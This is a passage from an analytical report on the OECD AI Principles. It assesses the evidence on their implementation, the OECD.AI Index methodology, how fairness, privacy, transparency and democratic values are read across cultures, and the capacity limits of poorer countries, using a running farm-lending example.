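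Several of the policies in the review were still proposals, and some did not last. The OECD cites Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that later lapsed, under four of the ten headings. Two of the largest American sums under the research heading were a budget request for $1.8 billion and a proposal for $2.6 billion. The review also cites President Biden's executive order on AI, which called for workers to have "a seat at the table". The Trump administration revoked that order in 2025. Stanford HAI notes that the administration rescinded earlier AI directives that year.

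Other examples in the review are better evidence of delivery:

- Helsinki and Amsterdam had opened public registers that show how the cities use algorithms.
- Dutch public authorities had to assess the effect of their algorithms on fundamental rights.
- Spain had approved the statutes of an agency to supervise AI and appointed its governing body.

Anyone can check whether a register exists and what it contains. The review doesn't show whether residents have used the registers, or whether the Dutch assessments have stopped a harmful system. It describes monitoring and evaluation of national strategies as "still rare", names Canada as an exception, and predicts that the practice will spread as strategies mature.

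### What governments told the OECD

In December 2023 the OECD sent a questionnaire to the government delegates in its working party on AI. Most Adherents that replied said adhering had positive results, and a few were neutral. They found the Recommendation useful as a basis for national strategies and as a common reference when dealing with other governments. Some also valued it as a reason to bring universities, companies and civil society into policymaking.

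The governments' main complaint was that the five principles were too broad to turn easily into practical measures. Mittelstadt makes a similar objection, but these governments had accepted the principles. Some also lacked technical knowledge or money. They asked the OECD for detailed guidance, training, case studies, help with drafting policies and ways to compare their progress. The due diligence guidance of 2026 meets part of that request for companies, but it doesn't show a regulator how to choose between two definitions of fairness.

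Several governments thought the principles would not be enough to control AI's risks without regulation. One suggested that more work might be needed to find out how effective the principles were, especially against risks from the most advanced AI systems.

The review's charts are based on very few answers. Seventeen respondents chose the five greatest opportunities from generative AI, and productivity came first. Only seven chose the greatest risks, with cybersecurity threats and disinformation at the top. The review nevertheless attributes this view of the risks to "most Adherents", although seven is about 15 percent of the 46.

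The review doesn't give the number of governments that answered the questions about implementation, so the complaint about breadth could be common or could come from a handful of officials. The officials who responded worked on AI policy themselves and had some reason to describe the results of adhering to the Principles favourably, which makes their criticisms more convincing than their praise.

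### The policy database since 2024

The OECD has replaced its old database with the AI Policy Navigator, which covers more than 1,300 initiatives from over 80 jurisdictions, according to the OECD's *Introducing GAIIN*. That is at least 280 more initiatives than in January 2024. The 80 jurisdictions may include international bodies as well as countries, because in April 2026 the OECD still described the Navigator as covering more than 80 "jurisdictions and organisations".

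The increase doesn't measure how many policies governments have adopted since the review. The OECD redesigned the tool to draw on more sources, and its own analysts add entries alongside the national contact points. A 2021 policy that an analyst found in 2025 would raise the total as much as a new one.

The initiatives also vary enormously in size. One entry, the OECD's *Global AI Initiatives Navigator (GAIIN)* (2025), describes the Navigator itself, a website that lists policies. In a simple count, it counts as much as a research programme costing hundreds of millions of euros. The Navigator is more useful for looking up what a particular country has done. Each entry shows who added it and when it was last updated, so readers can spot entries that have gone years without an update.

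In a study for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, Aaronson (2023) examined an earlier version of the database. Of 814 government programmes, the study found only four with a published evaluation of whether they had worked.

The study's table of initiatives by 62 governments also includes some with origins decades before the 2019 Recommendation. Italy listed its Cineca supercomputing centre, which belongs to a research consortium that began in 1969. Belgium listed a research programme from 1986, and Australia one from 1991 that supports collaboration between researchers and industry. These programmes may well help AI research today, but the Recommendation can't have caused them. A government that wanted to show how much it was doing could list existing programmes in the survey.

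More than four evaluations may exist, because a ministry may have kept one to itself or published it where a researcher would struggle to find it. Many of the programmes were also too new to judge, since a research grant can take a decade to produce anything useful. But in 2024 the OECD, which had access to the officials who ran these policies, also described evaluation as rare. Two such different sources are unlikely to have missed a large body of published evaluations.

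### The OECD.AI Index

In February 2026, the OECD published a more systematic measure, the OECD.AI Index, which combines statistics about each country's AI policies and capabilities into comparable scores (OECD, 2026). The index has five components, one for each recommendation to governments. Each component has sub-components, each with one or more of the 28 indicators.

#### How the scores work

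The first step is harmonisation, which makes data from different sources comparable. If one country reports research spending by calendar year in euros and another by financial year in yen, statisticians have to convert both to a common basis. They then fill gaps in the data with estimates, which is called imputation. The next step is normalisation, which puts every indicator on the same scale so that, for example, a number of supercomputers can be combined with a percentage of schools. The last two steps are weighting, which determines how much each indicator counts, and aggregation, which combines the results into a score for each component and for the country.

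An invented example with two indicators shows why these choices matter. It uses a common form of normalisation that sets the lowest value in the group to 0 and the highest to 1. The OECD's scales and weights may differ.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power per million people (group range 0 to 50) | 40, which becomes 0.8 | 10, which becomes 0.2 |
| Public datasets open to everyone (group range 20% to 70%) | 30%, which becomes 0.2 | 60%, which becomes 0.8 |
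| Score if both count equally | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Score if computing counts for 60% | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| Score if open data counts for 60% | 0.44 | 0.56 |

The data are the same in all three cases, but either country can score higher. Missing data can have a similar effect. If Country B had not reported its open datasets, statisticians might estimate the share at 45 percent, halfway between the lowest and highest values. Its score with equal weights would then fall from 0.50 to 0.35, although nothing in the country had changed.

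Averages also let a strength offset a weakness. A country with excellent laboratories and no help for displaced workers can score the same as one that does moderately well on both.

#### Results and limits

The OECD calculated the Index for 2023 and 2024 and tested how sensitive the results were to its methods. Scores differed greatly between countries and between the five components, according to a Ukrainian summary of the paper, the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026). The differences between components make the separate scores more useful than a single total, because a government can use them to see which areas, such as skills, need work.

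The OECD has since put the Index online, with a page for each component and profiles of individual countries. It says the Index is "not intended as a country ranking" and is not an absolute measure of implementation. The OECD plans to update it every year, but warns readers to interpret changes in a country's score carefully because the indicators may also change. Journalists will probably rank the countries anyway, and a government that cares about its position could improve its score by concentrating on what the indicators measure.

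The OECD originally planned a broader index. An earlier page, the OECD's *AI Index*, proposed a measure based on all ten principles that would assess whether AI policies were trustworthy and benefited "people and planet". The measure was meant to cover as many countries as possible and inform the 2024 review. The published Index came out almost two years after that review. It covers only OECD members and only the five recommendations to governments, not the five principles for those who build and use AI.

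Leaving out the five principles is a serious limitation. A country could score well on research, computing and skills even if its banks refused loans without explanation. The omission probably reflects the available data. Governments already collect figures on research and education, but few if any could say what share of their lenders give refused applicants a usable explanation.

The Index also leaves out every Adherent outside the OECD. The OECD credits experts from Brazil and Saudi Arabia with contributing to the technical paper, but neither country has a score. Egypt, Peru and Singapore don't have one either. The OECD aims to add other Adherents and GPAI members when it has comparable data. Until then, its most detailed measure of implementation does not cover the countries that would best show whether the Recommendation works outside the group that wrote it.

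Even for OECD members, the Index can't show whether adopting the Recommendation made a difference. All 38 are Adherents, so it has no non-adopters to compare them with. Its scores begin in 2023, four years after they adopted the text, so it has no earlier scores to compare with either.

### An outside index of democratic values

Other organisations publish country indexes, and the Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how they work. Several of the best known, such as the International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, mainly measure whether a country is ready to use AI, so they are little help in judging whether it follows the OECD's principles.

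The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American research and advocacy group, comes closer. The 2025 edition of its *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* scores countries on 12 questions and groups them into tiers. One question is whether a country has endorsed the OECD AI Principles, and another is whether it is implementing them. Others cover topics such as independent oversight of AI and a legal right to algorithmic transparency. Each question earns a country one point for "yes", half a point for "partly" and nothing for "no".

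Asking about endorsement and implementation separately is better than counting signatures. But the two questions count equally, so a government that has signed the text and carried out only part of it gets 1.5 points out of 2. Signing a non-binding text takes very little effort, and it is hard to see why it should earn as many points as years of work on regulators and laws.

The implementation score also depends on judgement. Researchers decide from laws, strategies and official statements whether a country deserves "yes" or "partly", and two careful people could disagree. CAIDP also has political aims. It campaigns for governments to join the Council of Europe's AI treaty and to prohibit AI systems that undermine human rights. That doesn't make its scores wrong, and its independence from governments is an advantage over a database that governments fill in themselves. But the index measures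 the quality of a country's commitments and institutions more than how people are treated.

### Evidence of delivery and effects

Some of the evidence goes beyond announcements to what governments have done. Recommendation 2.1 encourages governments to publish data that others can reuse, and an OECD index measures how well they do this. The average score rose from 0.48 in the 2023 edition to 0.53 in the 2025 edition, Digital Watch reports, although governments have many reasons besides AI to open their data.

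The same report, which covers 36 OECD members and eight candidate countries, found that countries tend to be better at setting strategies than at implementing and monitoring them. The finding concerns digital government as a whole, but the ministries that run digital services often run AI programmes too, and there is no obvious reason they would follow through better on AI.

The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) looks more closely at what EU member states have done under a shared plan, using a survey and interviews with policymakers. Interviews can reveal delays or unspent budgets that would not show up in a database entry, but they depend on what officials know and are willing to admit. The people a programme is supposed to help may see it differently.

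There is much less evidence about effects. The OECD uses media reports to track AI incidents, which are cases of harm from AI. The average rose from 92 a month in 2022 to 324 a month in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote by Mathias Cormann OECD Secretary-General India AI Impact*. One could read this increase as a sign that the principles have failed, since governments were adding hundreds of policies to the database over the same period.

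That conclusion would go too far, because the number of incidents could triple even if each AI system became safer. Far more people used AI in 2025 than in 2022, when ChatGPT had just appeared, and journalists paid more attention to AI. For the same reason, a fall in the number wouldn't prove that the policies were working. The count becomes more informative if researchers can compare it with how much people use AI.

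Researchers could learn more about principle 1.3 from a modest study in Korea, where the new AI law makes lenders explain their results, than from many more entries in the database. They could record how many refused applicants receive an explanation they understand, how many challenge the decision, and how many then get the loan. They would need to begin before the government starts to impose fines, and to collect the same figures in a country without such a law.

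## Do the principles mean the same thing in different cultures and political systems?

Governments, companies and researchers in every region generally say AI should be fair, transparent, safe, accountable and respectful of privacy, but they agree less about what those words require. Most of the documented differences concern what people would add to a principle or who should apply it, and the OECD's wording allows for both. "Democratic values" is the hardest case, because some governments that accepted the phrase restrict the freedoms it usually refers to.

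### How far the agreement on words goes

The best-known evidence of agreement comes from Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), who collected 84 sets of AI guidelines and sorted their contents into 11 principles. No principle appeared in all 84, but transparency appeared in 73, justice or fairness in 68, avoiding harm and responsibility in 60 each, and privacy in 47. Only 13 mentioned dignity, and six mentioned solidarity.

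The five most common ideas cover much of the OECD's principles 1.2 to 1.5. The researchers stopped collecting documents on 23 April 2019, a month before the OECD adopted its text, so the organisations in the sample can't have copied the final Recommendation. They may still have drawn on the same experts and earlier guidelines as the OECD.

The sample was far from global, with 34 of the 84 documents coming from the United States and the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued one of its own, and none of the documents came from China. The researchers included only texts in English, German, French, Italian and Greek, so a guideline written in Chinese, Arabic or Portuguese could be included only if it had been translated.

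Even these mostly Western documents differed on what the principles meant, why they mattered, whom they applied to and how to carry them out. On transparency, some called for developers to disclose source code, while others called for them to disclose a system's limitations or who was responsible for it. Companies mostly suggested technical solutions, whereas data protection offices and non-profit groups favoured audits. A company and a regulator can therefore disagree about a principle even when they share a culture.

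In *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) tried to cover every inhabited continent. They searched 100 documents and websites for keywords such as "fair" and "transparen", and recorded 521 occurrences. Eleven principles, including privacy, fairness, safety and human rights, appeared on most continents. But 167 occurrences came from the United States and only six from Africa, all from one South African research institute. South America's 14 came from Chile and Colombia. Tidjon and Khomh count 29 countries, but they list Amsterdam and the Netherlands separately.

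Tidjon and Khomh also concluded, wrongly, that the OECD principles omitted privacy. They compared only the OECD's five headings, where privacy did not appear until 2024, but the text of principle 1.2 already named it. Anyone repeating the comparison today would conclude that the OECD had since added privacy, although AI actors' duty to respect it has hardly changed.

Coding by keyword also hid a real difference. The South African institute had recommended protecting "individual and collective privacy rights" when data cross borders. The method counted this as another occurrence of "privacy", the same as a European guideline that protects only individuals, and ignored the word "collective", which showed the difference in meaning.

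Longer lists of guidelines don't solve these problems. In a foreword to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *The State of AI Ethics October 2020* (2020), the UN technology adviser Danit Gal counted more than 180 sets of "largely repetitive" principles and saw clear consensus on some of them. Gal also described most AI ethics initiatives as focused on the West, so more documents from Western countries would add little evidence about other regions.

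### Fairness and caste in India

India, which welcomed the G20 text but is not an Adherent, shows how much can depend on what fairness means locally. *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond* (Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues, 2021) draws on interviews with 36 researchers, activists and lawyers with long experience working with marginalised communities or on social justice, and on Indian AI projects, policy documents and news reports.

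The researchers' first concern was which groups a fairness test covers. Most research on fair algorithms looks at race and gender, which dominate American public debate, and borrows ideas from American law. In India, caste and religion are also major grounds of discrimination. Caste is a ranked identity that people inherit at birth, and Dalits are ranked lowest. A lender could test its credit scores for gender bias, pass, and still unfairly refuse loans to Dalit farmers. The researchers cite earlier work that documented caste discrimination in farm lending.

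India's reservations policy sets aside public university places and government jobs for historically disadvantaged groups. A lender that followed the same idea would approve a minimum share of applicants from those groups, which would raise the same dispute as in the example of the valley and hill farmers. Principle 1.2 mentions both non-discrimination and social justice, so either side could cite it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that the OECD does not choose a fairness criterion.

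Datasets also leave out many Indians. About half had no internet access at the time of the study, and models fitted the habits of people who left many digital traces, typically middle-class men. A statistical test that compares groups in a dataset can't detect unfairness to people who aren't in it. Sambasivan and colleagues therefore warned that adjusting a model's outputs for India could be "window dressing" unless developers also dealt with the data, gave affected communities a say and faced scrutiny from journalists and researchers.

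The interviews are good evidence of how an imported test can miss local discrimination, but weaker evidence of what Indians in general consider fair, because the researchers chose people who work with the victims of discrimination. The interviewees objected that AI systems discriminated against people and that the usual tests did not detect it. This is not a rejection of principle 1.2, which forbids such discrimination.

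In a newer study, *Lost in Translation*, Oguine, Oguine and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experts from ten countries, including Bangladesh, Ghana, Jamaica, Kenya, Mexico and Nigeria. These experts tended to define fairness as equal access to AI and a voice in its design, rather than equal results from a model. One said, "you can't call it fair if people cannot even access it". By that definition, the farm lender's first failure would be that people without phones get no score.

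The OECD deals with such exclusion mainly under inclusive growth (1.1) and the digital ecosystem (2.2), so the experts and the OECD may want similar things but use different terms for them. The choice of term still matters, because AI actors should respect fairness but need only pursue inclusive growth.

### Privacy and autonomy when a person is part of a group

Principle 1.2 includes individual autonomy and privacy. Both are easiest to apply to a person who makes her own choices and controls her own information, but some traditions start from people's relationships with one another.

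Ubuntu, a tradition of thought from southern Africa, holds that a person becomes a person through other people. Sabelo Mhlambi's *From Rationality to Relationality* (2020) contrasts this with a Western tradition that bases personhood on the individual's ability to reason, and argues that relationships should be the starting point for governing AI. On this view, an AI system can do wrong by damaging the bonds within a community, even if no member could show an individual loss.

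One practical consequence is group privacy. A farmer who shares her phone records with a lender also reveals when she calls her sister, neighbour and pastor. A rule based on individual consent might require the lender to ask only the farmer, while a group rule would give the others a claim too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* associates Ubuntu with such shared interests in data about relatives and networks, but notes that these interests are hard to turn into working rules. Someone must decide whether the family, the village or the farmers' co-operative speaks for the group, and what happens if the farmer wants the loan but her brother objects.

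Confucian thought also describes people through their relationships. A person is a child, parent, friend or official, and each role brings duties. These duties can protect privacy, though one might expect them to weaken it. In a well-known passage of the *Analects*, the collection of Confucius's sayings, a duke praises a man who testified against his own father for stealing a sheep. Confucius replies that, where he comes from, fathers and sons cover for each other, so on this account a family may keep a secret even from the authorities.

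Modern law is another reason not to infer a country's view of privacy from its philosophy. China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people ask for an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them, and refuse decisions made by software alone. The law also exempts state bodies from telling people about data collection if doing so would impede their official duties, an exemption that owes more to state power than to Confucian philosophy.

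Oguine and colleagues found that the experts they interviewed often described privacy as something families and communities negotiate together. One contrasted the Western "my privacy" with Māori families, who talk about "us rather than I". But the study lists that speaker under Bangladesh, so the remark may not describe the speaker's own culture. The researchers also asked participants to define each value "based on your cultural context", which invited them to look for differences. They approached 62 people and completed 14 interviews, too few to show how common any view is. The interviews do show that experts can describe a specific alternative to individual consent, and that some think privacy laws don't account for it.

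Group privacy mostly adds protection, so it fits within principle 1.2. It conflicts with the principle when a group overrules one of its members. If a husband could give his wife's messages to a lender against her will, the family's authority would override her autonomy, which is one of the values listed in the principle. Ubuntu does not necessarily support the husband, since Mhlambi presents it as a basis for human rights, not as a replacement for them.

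### Explanations that people can use

Principle 1.3 is meant to help people understand and challenge what an AI system produces. In Oguine and colleagues' study, one participant described farmers who asked how an AI tool knew whether it was going to rain. Nobody could tell them, and they became uncomfortable about sharing their data. The experts valued transparency mainly as a reason to trust a system and a way to hold someone accountable. They considered technical descriptions insufficient and wanted explanations in local languages, with examples from everyday life.

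This is close to the OECD's request for plain information, but it changes what a developer should deliver. A lender could publish its scoring factors in English and call itself transparent, but a farmer who speaks Bengali and reads little might learn more from a loan officer who visited her and compared her case with her neighbour's.

But trust is a less reliable goal than understanding. The officer might reassure the farmer so well that she never notices a mistake in her records. One guideline that Jobin and colleagues reviewed explicitly warned against excessive trust in AI. An explanation under principle 1.3 should let the farmer dispute the result, even if it makes her trust the bank less.

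Experts from the same country also gave different accounts. Another participant from Bangladesh said that users "don't really care how the system is working" as long as it is convenient. Both accounts could be accurate, because people may ignore how an app works while it saves them time but demand reasons when it affects a harvest or a loan. The stakes of a decision may therefore matter as much as the culture, which is consistent with the OECD's phrase "appropriate to the context".

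### Which principles people put first

Besides interviewing people about what a principle means to them, researchers can run experiments to see what they would give up for it. For *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 829 people in Australia, China, Germany and the United States. Each participant chose 11 times between two imaginary AI systems, each with four of 11 possible ethical features, such as protecting privacy or being fair. Some participants imagined using the system for medical treatment, some for a bank loan and some for education.

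The researchers used the choices to calculate a weight for each feature. A higher weight means that the feature made people more likely to choose a system. Privacy had the highest weight overall (0.23), followed by fairness (0.18) and transparency (0.16). Sustainability and solidarity came last. German preferences were the closest to the overall average, and Americans differed clearly from it only in valuing trust more. Australian and Chinese participants differed more from the average. Australians gave more weight to privacy and avoiding harm, and Chinese participants gave less.

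| Feature | Australia | Germany | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.08 |
| Avoiding harm | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Transparency | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Fairness | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

The weights imply that if two systems differed only in whether they protected privacy, about 59 percent of the Australian participants would choose the one that did, compared with about 52 percent of the Chinese participants.

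The low Chinese figures could mean that people there cared less about the features or that they chose less consistently. Comparing features within each country partly avoids this problem. Privacy counted for more than twice as much as fairness in Australia, about the same in Germany and about half as much in China, so the order of priorities differed, not just the strength of feeling.

Culture may not be the whole explanation. A different company recruited the Chinese participants, who were on average almost ten years younger than the American ones. The type of decision also mattered. Among people who imagined applying for a loan, fairness replaced privacy as the most valued feature. Of all participants, 47 percent fell into a group that showed little preference for any feature except responsibility.

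Existing law may influence values too. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of research on people who build AI, reports that these practitioners consistently ranked privacy first in surveys, and links this to strong privacy regulation. "Western values" are not a single set of priorities either, as the review also describes differences within Europe. Germany's tradition of workers' councils helped establish ethical frameworks in companies, while Norwegian practitioners stressed involving users in design.

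*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports a larger survey that covered more of the world. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States chose between hypothetical proposals for regulating AI. The proposals varied in whether they favoured safety or innovation, government or company control, and national or international rules.

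Across the whole sample, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it favoured safety over innovation. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. People in China also favoured safety, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Respondents disagreed more about who should regulate AI. Those in China, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred government control to self-regulation by companies. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people may be more open to private rules where the state is less equipped to govern complex technology.

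The survey covered AI in workplaces, policing and war and did not mention the OECD, but its results support the idea that people in very different countries could accept a principle like 1.4, on safety, while wanting different institutions to enforce it. Neither this survey nor Carroll and colleagues' experiment included Egypt, Saudi Arabia or any low-income country.

### "Democratic values" where the government is not democratic

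Under principle 1.2, AI actors should respect democratic values, but the Council did not define the term. The examples that follow it include freedom, equality, dignity and privacy, but not elections, political parties or a free press. The duty falls on people who build and use AI, so a government does not have to become democratic to adhere.

This helps explain how such different states could accept the same text. Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, classified Egypt, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye as "not free" in its 2025 survey and Singapore as "partly free". Türkiye is a founding member of the OECD, so the gap between the phrase and political practice exists inside the organisation as well as among newer Adherents.

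In Egypt, principle 1.2 has a fairly clear meaning for a private company. A bank in Cairo could refuse to let officials search its phone records for critics of the government, and could design its system so that few employees can see the records. Applying the principle is harder when the state uses AI. If a security agency identifies peaceful protesters by their faces so that police can arrest them, the agency is the AI actor, and principle 1.2 contains no exception for it.

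Egyptians also have a source for these rights that does not depend on the OECD. In 1982, Egypt ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that protects privacy, free expression and the right to vote in genuine elections. The government would find it hard to argue that such rights are foreign to its commitments. Saudi Arabia and Singapore have not joined the treaty. Under the OECD's 2024 passage on disinformation, AI actors should respect freedoms that "applicable" international law protects, and a government outside the treaty could argue that less of that law applies to it.

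A government could also use the same passage to justify censorship. A 2018 Egyptian law lets the media regulator block personal accounts with more than 5,000 followers for publishing false news. If the regulator used AI to find such accounts, it could describe this as addressing disinformation. The Council's reference to freedom of expression rules out silencing accurate criticism this way, but the OECD has no procedure for a blocked journalist to complain.

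China's official values share many words with the OECD principles, but the words don't always mean the same thing. The Communist Party's 12 "core socialist values" include democracy, freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law, all of which have close counterparts in principle 1.2. Since 2023, Chinese rules have required generative AI services to uphold those values and to block content that incites people to overthrow state power or the socialist system. A chatbot that refuses to discuss criticism of the party may comply with these rules, but it does not respect freedom in the ordinary sense.

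China welcomed the G20 version of the principles but has not adhered to the OECD's, so it has not broken a promise to the OECD. India, Indonesia and South Africa are in the same position, but they hold competitive elections, so "democratic values" probably isn't the main reason they have not adhered.

Adherence to the principles gives critics in a state like Egypt a sentence to quote. It also gives the government some respectability while requiring little of it. The sentence is more useful to critics if courts, journalists or regulators are free enough to act on it, but those are the institutions an undemocratic government is most likely to restrict.

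### Do the principles export Western values?

Gwagwa and Mollema (2024), in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, argue that powerful countries are imposing their AI rules and values on the global South. One injustice they describe is cultural imposition, in which people have to live with rules and technologies that others designed around their own way of life. The other is hermeneutical injustice, in which the dominant account of AI's risks and benefits excludes what some people know from experience. A Zambian participant in Oguine and colleagues' study similarly complained that outsiders treat whatever matches Western values as good and tell everyone else what human rights are.

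The history of the OECD text supports part of this criticism. No African country had a delegation in the expert group, and no low-income country has adhered to the principles. But a principle's origin doesn't determine whether it suits other people. Gwagwa and Mollema write that Western values are "not wrong per se". They want a global consensus based on the international human rights norms that UN members endorsed in Vienna in 1993, and they want the global South to help decide which harms and benefits matter. They object mainly to who has the power to decide, so a better text from the same drafters would not resolve their objection.

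They also point out that products can spread values, just as rules can. A chatbot trained mostly on Western websites may reflect Western assumptions, whether or not a government has accepted any principles. The OECD text could help a poorer country respond. For example, a regulator in Kenya could cite principle 1.3 when asking an American company how its system treats Swahili speakers.

Public opinion offers limited evidence on this dispute. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, reported by Stanford HAI, a median of 53 percent trusted the EU to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States and 27 percent for China. Most people apparently do not see European rules as a threat. But several of the countries were EU members, and people can trust a regulator to be effective without sharing its values.

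Others worry that governments and companies exploit cultural differences. In *Cultural Differences as Excuses?*, Pak-Hang Wong (2020) describes how someone can justify ignoring an ethical demand by claiming that a culture lacks a value, such as privacy, or holds a conflicting one, such as approval of state intervention. Wong still argues that supporters of human rights need to take cultural values seriously if their approach is to be truly global.

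When an appeal to culture looks like an excuse, it helps to ask who is making it. A ministry that runs surveillance cameras has an interest in saying that its citizens care little about privacy. The claim would be more convincing if it came from the people under surveillance and they could safely disagree. Indian activists meet this standard better than most governments do, because they criticise imported fairness tests for protecting vulnerable people too little.

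Some disagreements also turn out to be misunderstandings. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh and colleagues (2020) argue in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* that misunderstandings account for more of the distrust between East Asia and the West, and fundamental disagreements for less, than people often suppose. For example, Western media often reported that China's social credit system gave every citizen a single score, although no such national score existed.

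The same paper also argues that people can sometimes agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, a Confucian official, a human rights lawyer and a bank's shareholders could all agree on a rule that lets staff switch off a faulty credit-scoring system. The official might cite a duty of care, the lawyer the farmers' rights and the shareholders the cost of bad loans.

Agreeing on practices without agreeing on the reasons for them works well for much of principles 1.4 and 1.5, where practices such as testing and record-keeping serve many goals. It works less well when the reason for a rule determines how far the rule extends. Suppose everyone agrees that a person should review each refused loan. Once the software makes fewer mistakes than the staff, those who wanted fewer errors may drop the review, while those who believe that people deserve a human hearing will want to keep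 it.

Agreement on practice also fails when the parties want opposite results. For example, two governments could both require detailed records of who spoke to whom, but one might use them to help auditors investigate a faulty score and the other to help police find dissidents.

### When a local reading stops being a reading of the principle

Even a single company can struggle to decide how much local variation to allow. In *An Adaptive Responsible AI Governance Framework for Decentralized Organizations*, Jafari Meimandi, Reuel and colleagues (2025) studied a multinational whose 50 or more business units share one AI charter. The units applied it differently depending on their region and function. The researchers noted that existing frameworks rarely address how much variation is acceptable, and proposed shared minimum standards, with central advice, that let each unit decide how to meet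 them. The OECD offers shared terms and plenty of advice but has not set minimum standards for most of the terms in dispute.

The purpose of each principle sets a workable limit on how far governments can adapt it. They can change how people meet the principle, or extend its protection to more people and groups. They have abandoned it if their version permits the main thing it forbids, or if the people it should protect can no longer use it to object. The table applies this test to the farm lender.

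| Term | A local reading | No longer a reading |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Test scores for caste bias and reserve some loans for disadvantaged castes | Ignore caste because the imported test covers only race and gender |
| Privacy and autonomy | Let relatives have their numbers removed from a farmer's call records | Let the head of a household consent for an adult who objects |
| Explainability | Have an officer explain a refusal aloud in the farmer's language | Give no reasons because farmers supposedly would not understand them |
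| Democratic values | Consult village elders as well as elected councillors about the scheme | Search call records for supporters of an opposition party |

If group privacy let relatives block all use of the call records, a brother could veto his sister's loan. Removing only the relatives' numbers would protect them and harm her less, but it might still lower her score. Two countries could reasonably balance these interests differently, as long as the sister can challenge the result.

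The test also depends on who applies it. A government that judges its own interpretation of the principles will usually approve of it, and the OECD's reviews count policies without examining what each country means by fairness or democratic values. Disputes would provide better evidence. If a farmer who was denied a loan by a bank, or a journalist who was blocked by a ministry, can invoke the local version of a principle before an independent court or regulator and sometimes win, the principle still has force there.

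## Can countries with less money and fewer specialists carry the principles out?

Countries with little money and few AI specialists can partly carry out the principles. Telling applicants that software scores them costs a bank almost nothing, but checking whether the score is accurate takes data, computers and trained staff, and correcting it may depend on a company in another country. No low-income country has adhered to the Recommendation, so the best evidence comes from officials who helped the OECD design a policy tool, and from Egypt, the only lower-middle-income Adherent.

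### What the principles take for granted

Many of the Recommendation's clauses rely on institutions that richer countries mostly have already, although it doesn't list them. The table gives six, with what might go wrong in the farm-lending example if a country lacked one.

| What a country needs | Where the text relies on it | What happens to the farmer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators with technical staff | 1.4, 1.5 and 2.3 | Nobody outside the bank can check how the score performs after a flood |
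| A data protection law in force | 1.2 | She can't make the software company correct or delete her phone records |
| Computing power | 2.1 and 2.2 | Local researchers can't test or retrain a large model |
| Representative data, including in local languages | 1.2 and 2.1 | The software misjudges her because it learned from people unlike her |
| A court or office that hears complaints | 1.3 | She gets an explanation but can't use it |
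| Developers in the country | 1.2 to 1.5 | The engineers who could fix the score work under another government |

AI developers have far less money in some countries than in others. Egyptian AI start-ups received $79.4 million in venture capital in 2022, the second-highest total in Africa that year, according to the OECD's review of Egypt's AI policy (2024). Private investors put $285.9 billion into American AI in 2025, about 3,600 times as much, although the years and kinds of investment differ.

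Specialists are concentrated too. Almost 60 percent of the world's "elite" AI researchers are in the United States, according to *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. Regulators elsewhere have to recruit from the rest. Even the 13 African countries that had an AI strategy or draft policy by July 2025 would need far more experts to staff an inspection team.

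The EU, its member states and companies have a joint supercomputing programme with a budget of about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Egypt's government acknowledged in its first AI strategy that the country's universities and research institutes "do not have enough computing power to run AI".

More than 200 million people speak Swahili and 45 million speak Yoruba, but both languages are scarce in the online text that developers use to train language models. Money alone won't fill that gap, because copyright can restrict the use of text that already exists. Masakhane, a network of researchers working on African languages, wanted to use a public collection of biblical texts in more than 300 languages. The Jehovah's Witnesses in the United States held the copyright, and Masakhane ran into restrictions when it asked for formal access.

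An Indian welfare programme shows why people need somewhere to complain. Officials used an algorithm to detect fraud and removed 1.9 million claimants. A later check of 200,000 people found that the programme had wrongly removed 15,000 of them, or 7.5 percent. If the error rate was the same for everyone, about 140,000 people lost their benefits by mistake. According to Anthony and colleagues, front-line staff trusted the algorithm over claimants who brought documents to prove they were eligible. Better information about the algorithm would not have helped those claimants much unless someone with authority over the staff had listened to them.

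A country can start without all six things. The five principles depend mostly on laws, staff and complaint procedures, while expensive equipment matters more for the recommendations on research and infrastructure. An inspector doesn't need a supercomputer, for example, to check whether a bank tells loan applicants about its software. A poor country could therefore protect borrowers reasonably well long before it could build its own AI industry.

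### When the developer is in another country

Most of the duties in Section 1 fall on AI actors, and often only the developer can change how a system works. A country that imports its AI may have no legal power over the developer and little to bargain with. A small country could threaten to ban a product, but a ban would reduce the developer's sales only slightly and might deprive the country's own banks or hospitals of a useful tool.

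Anthony and colleagues describe further obstacles. Governments worry that strict rules will drive away investment. Multinationals tend to keep their policy and responsible-AI teams at headquarters, often in the United States, and use regional offices for sales and operations. A customer who complains about an algorithm may therefore reach a local representative who is not responsible for it. Developers also make important decisions before any importer sees the product. For example, the maker of a credit score decides how many reliable borrowers it is acceptable to refuse in order to avoid one bad loan.

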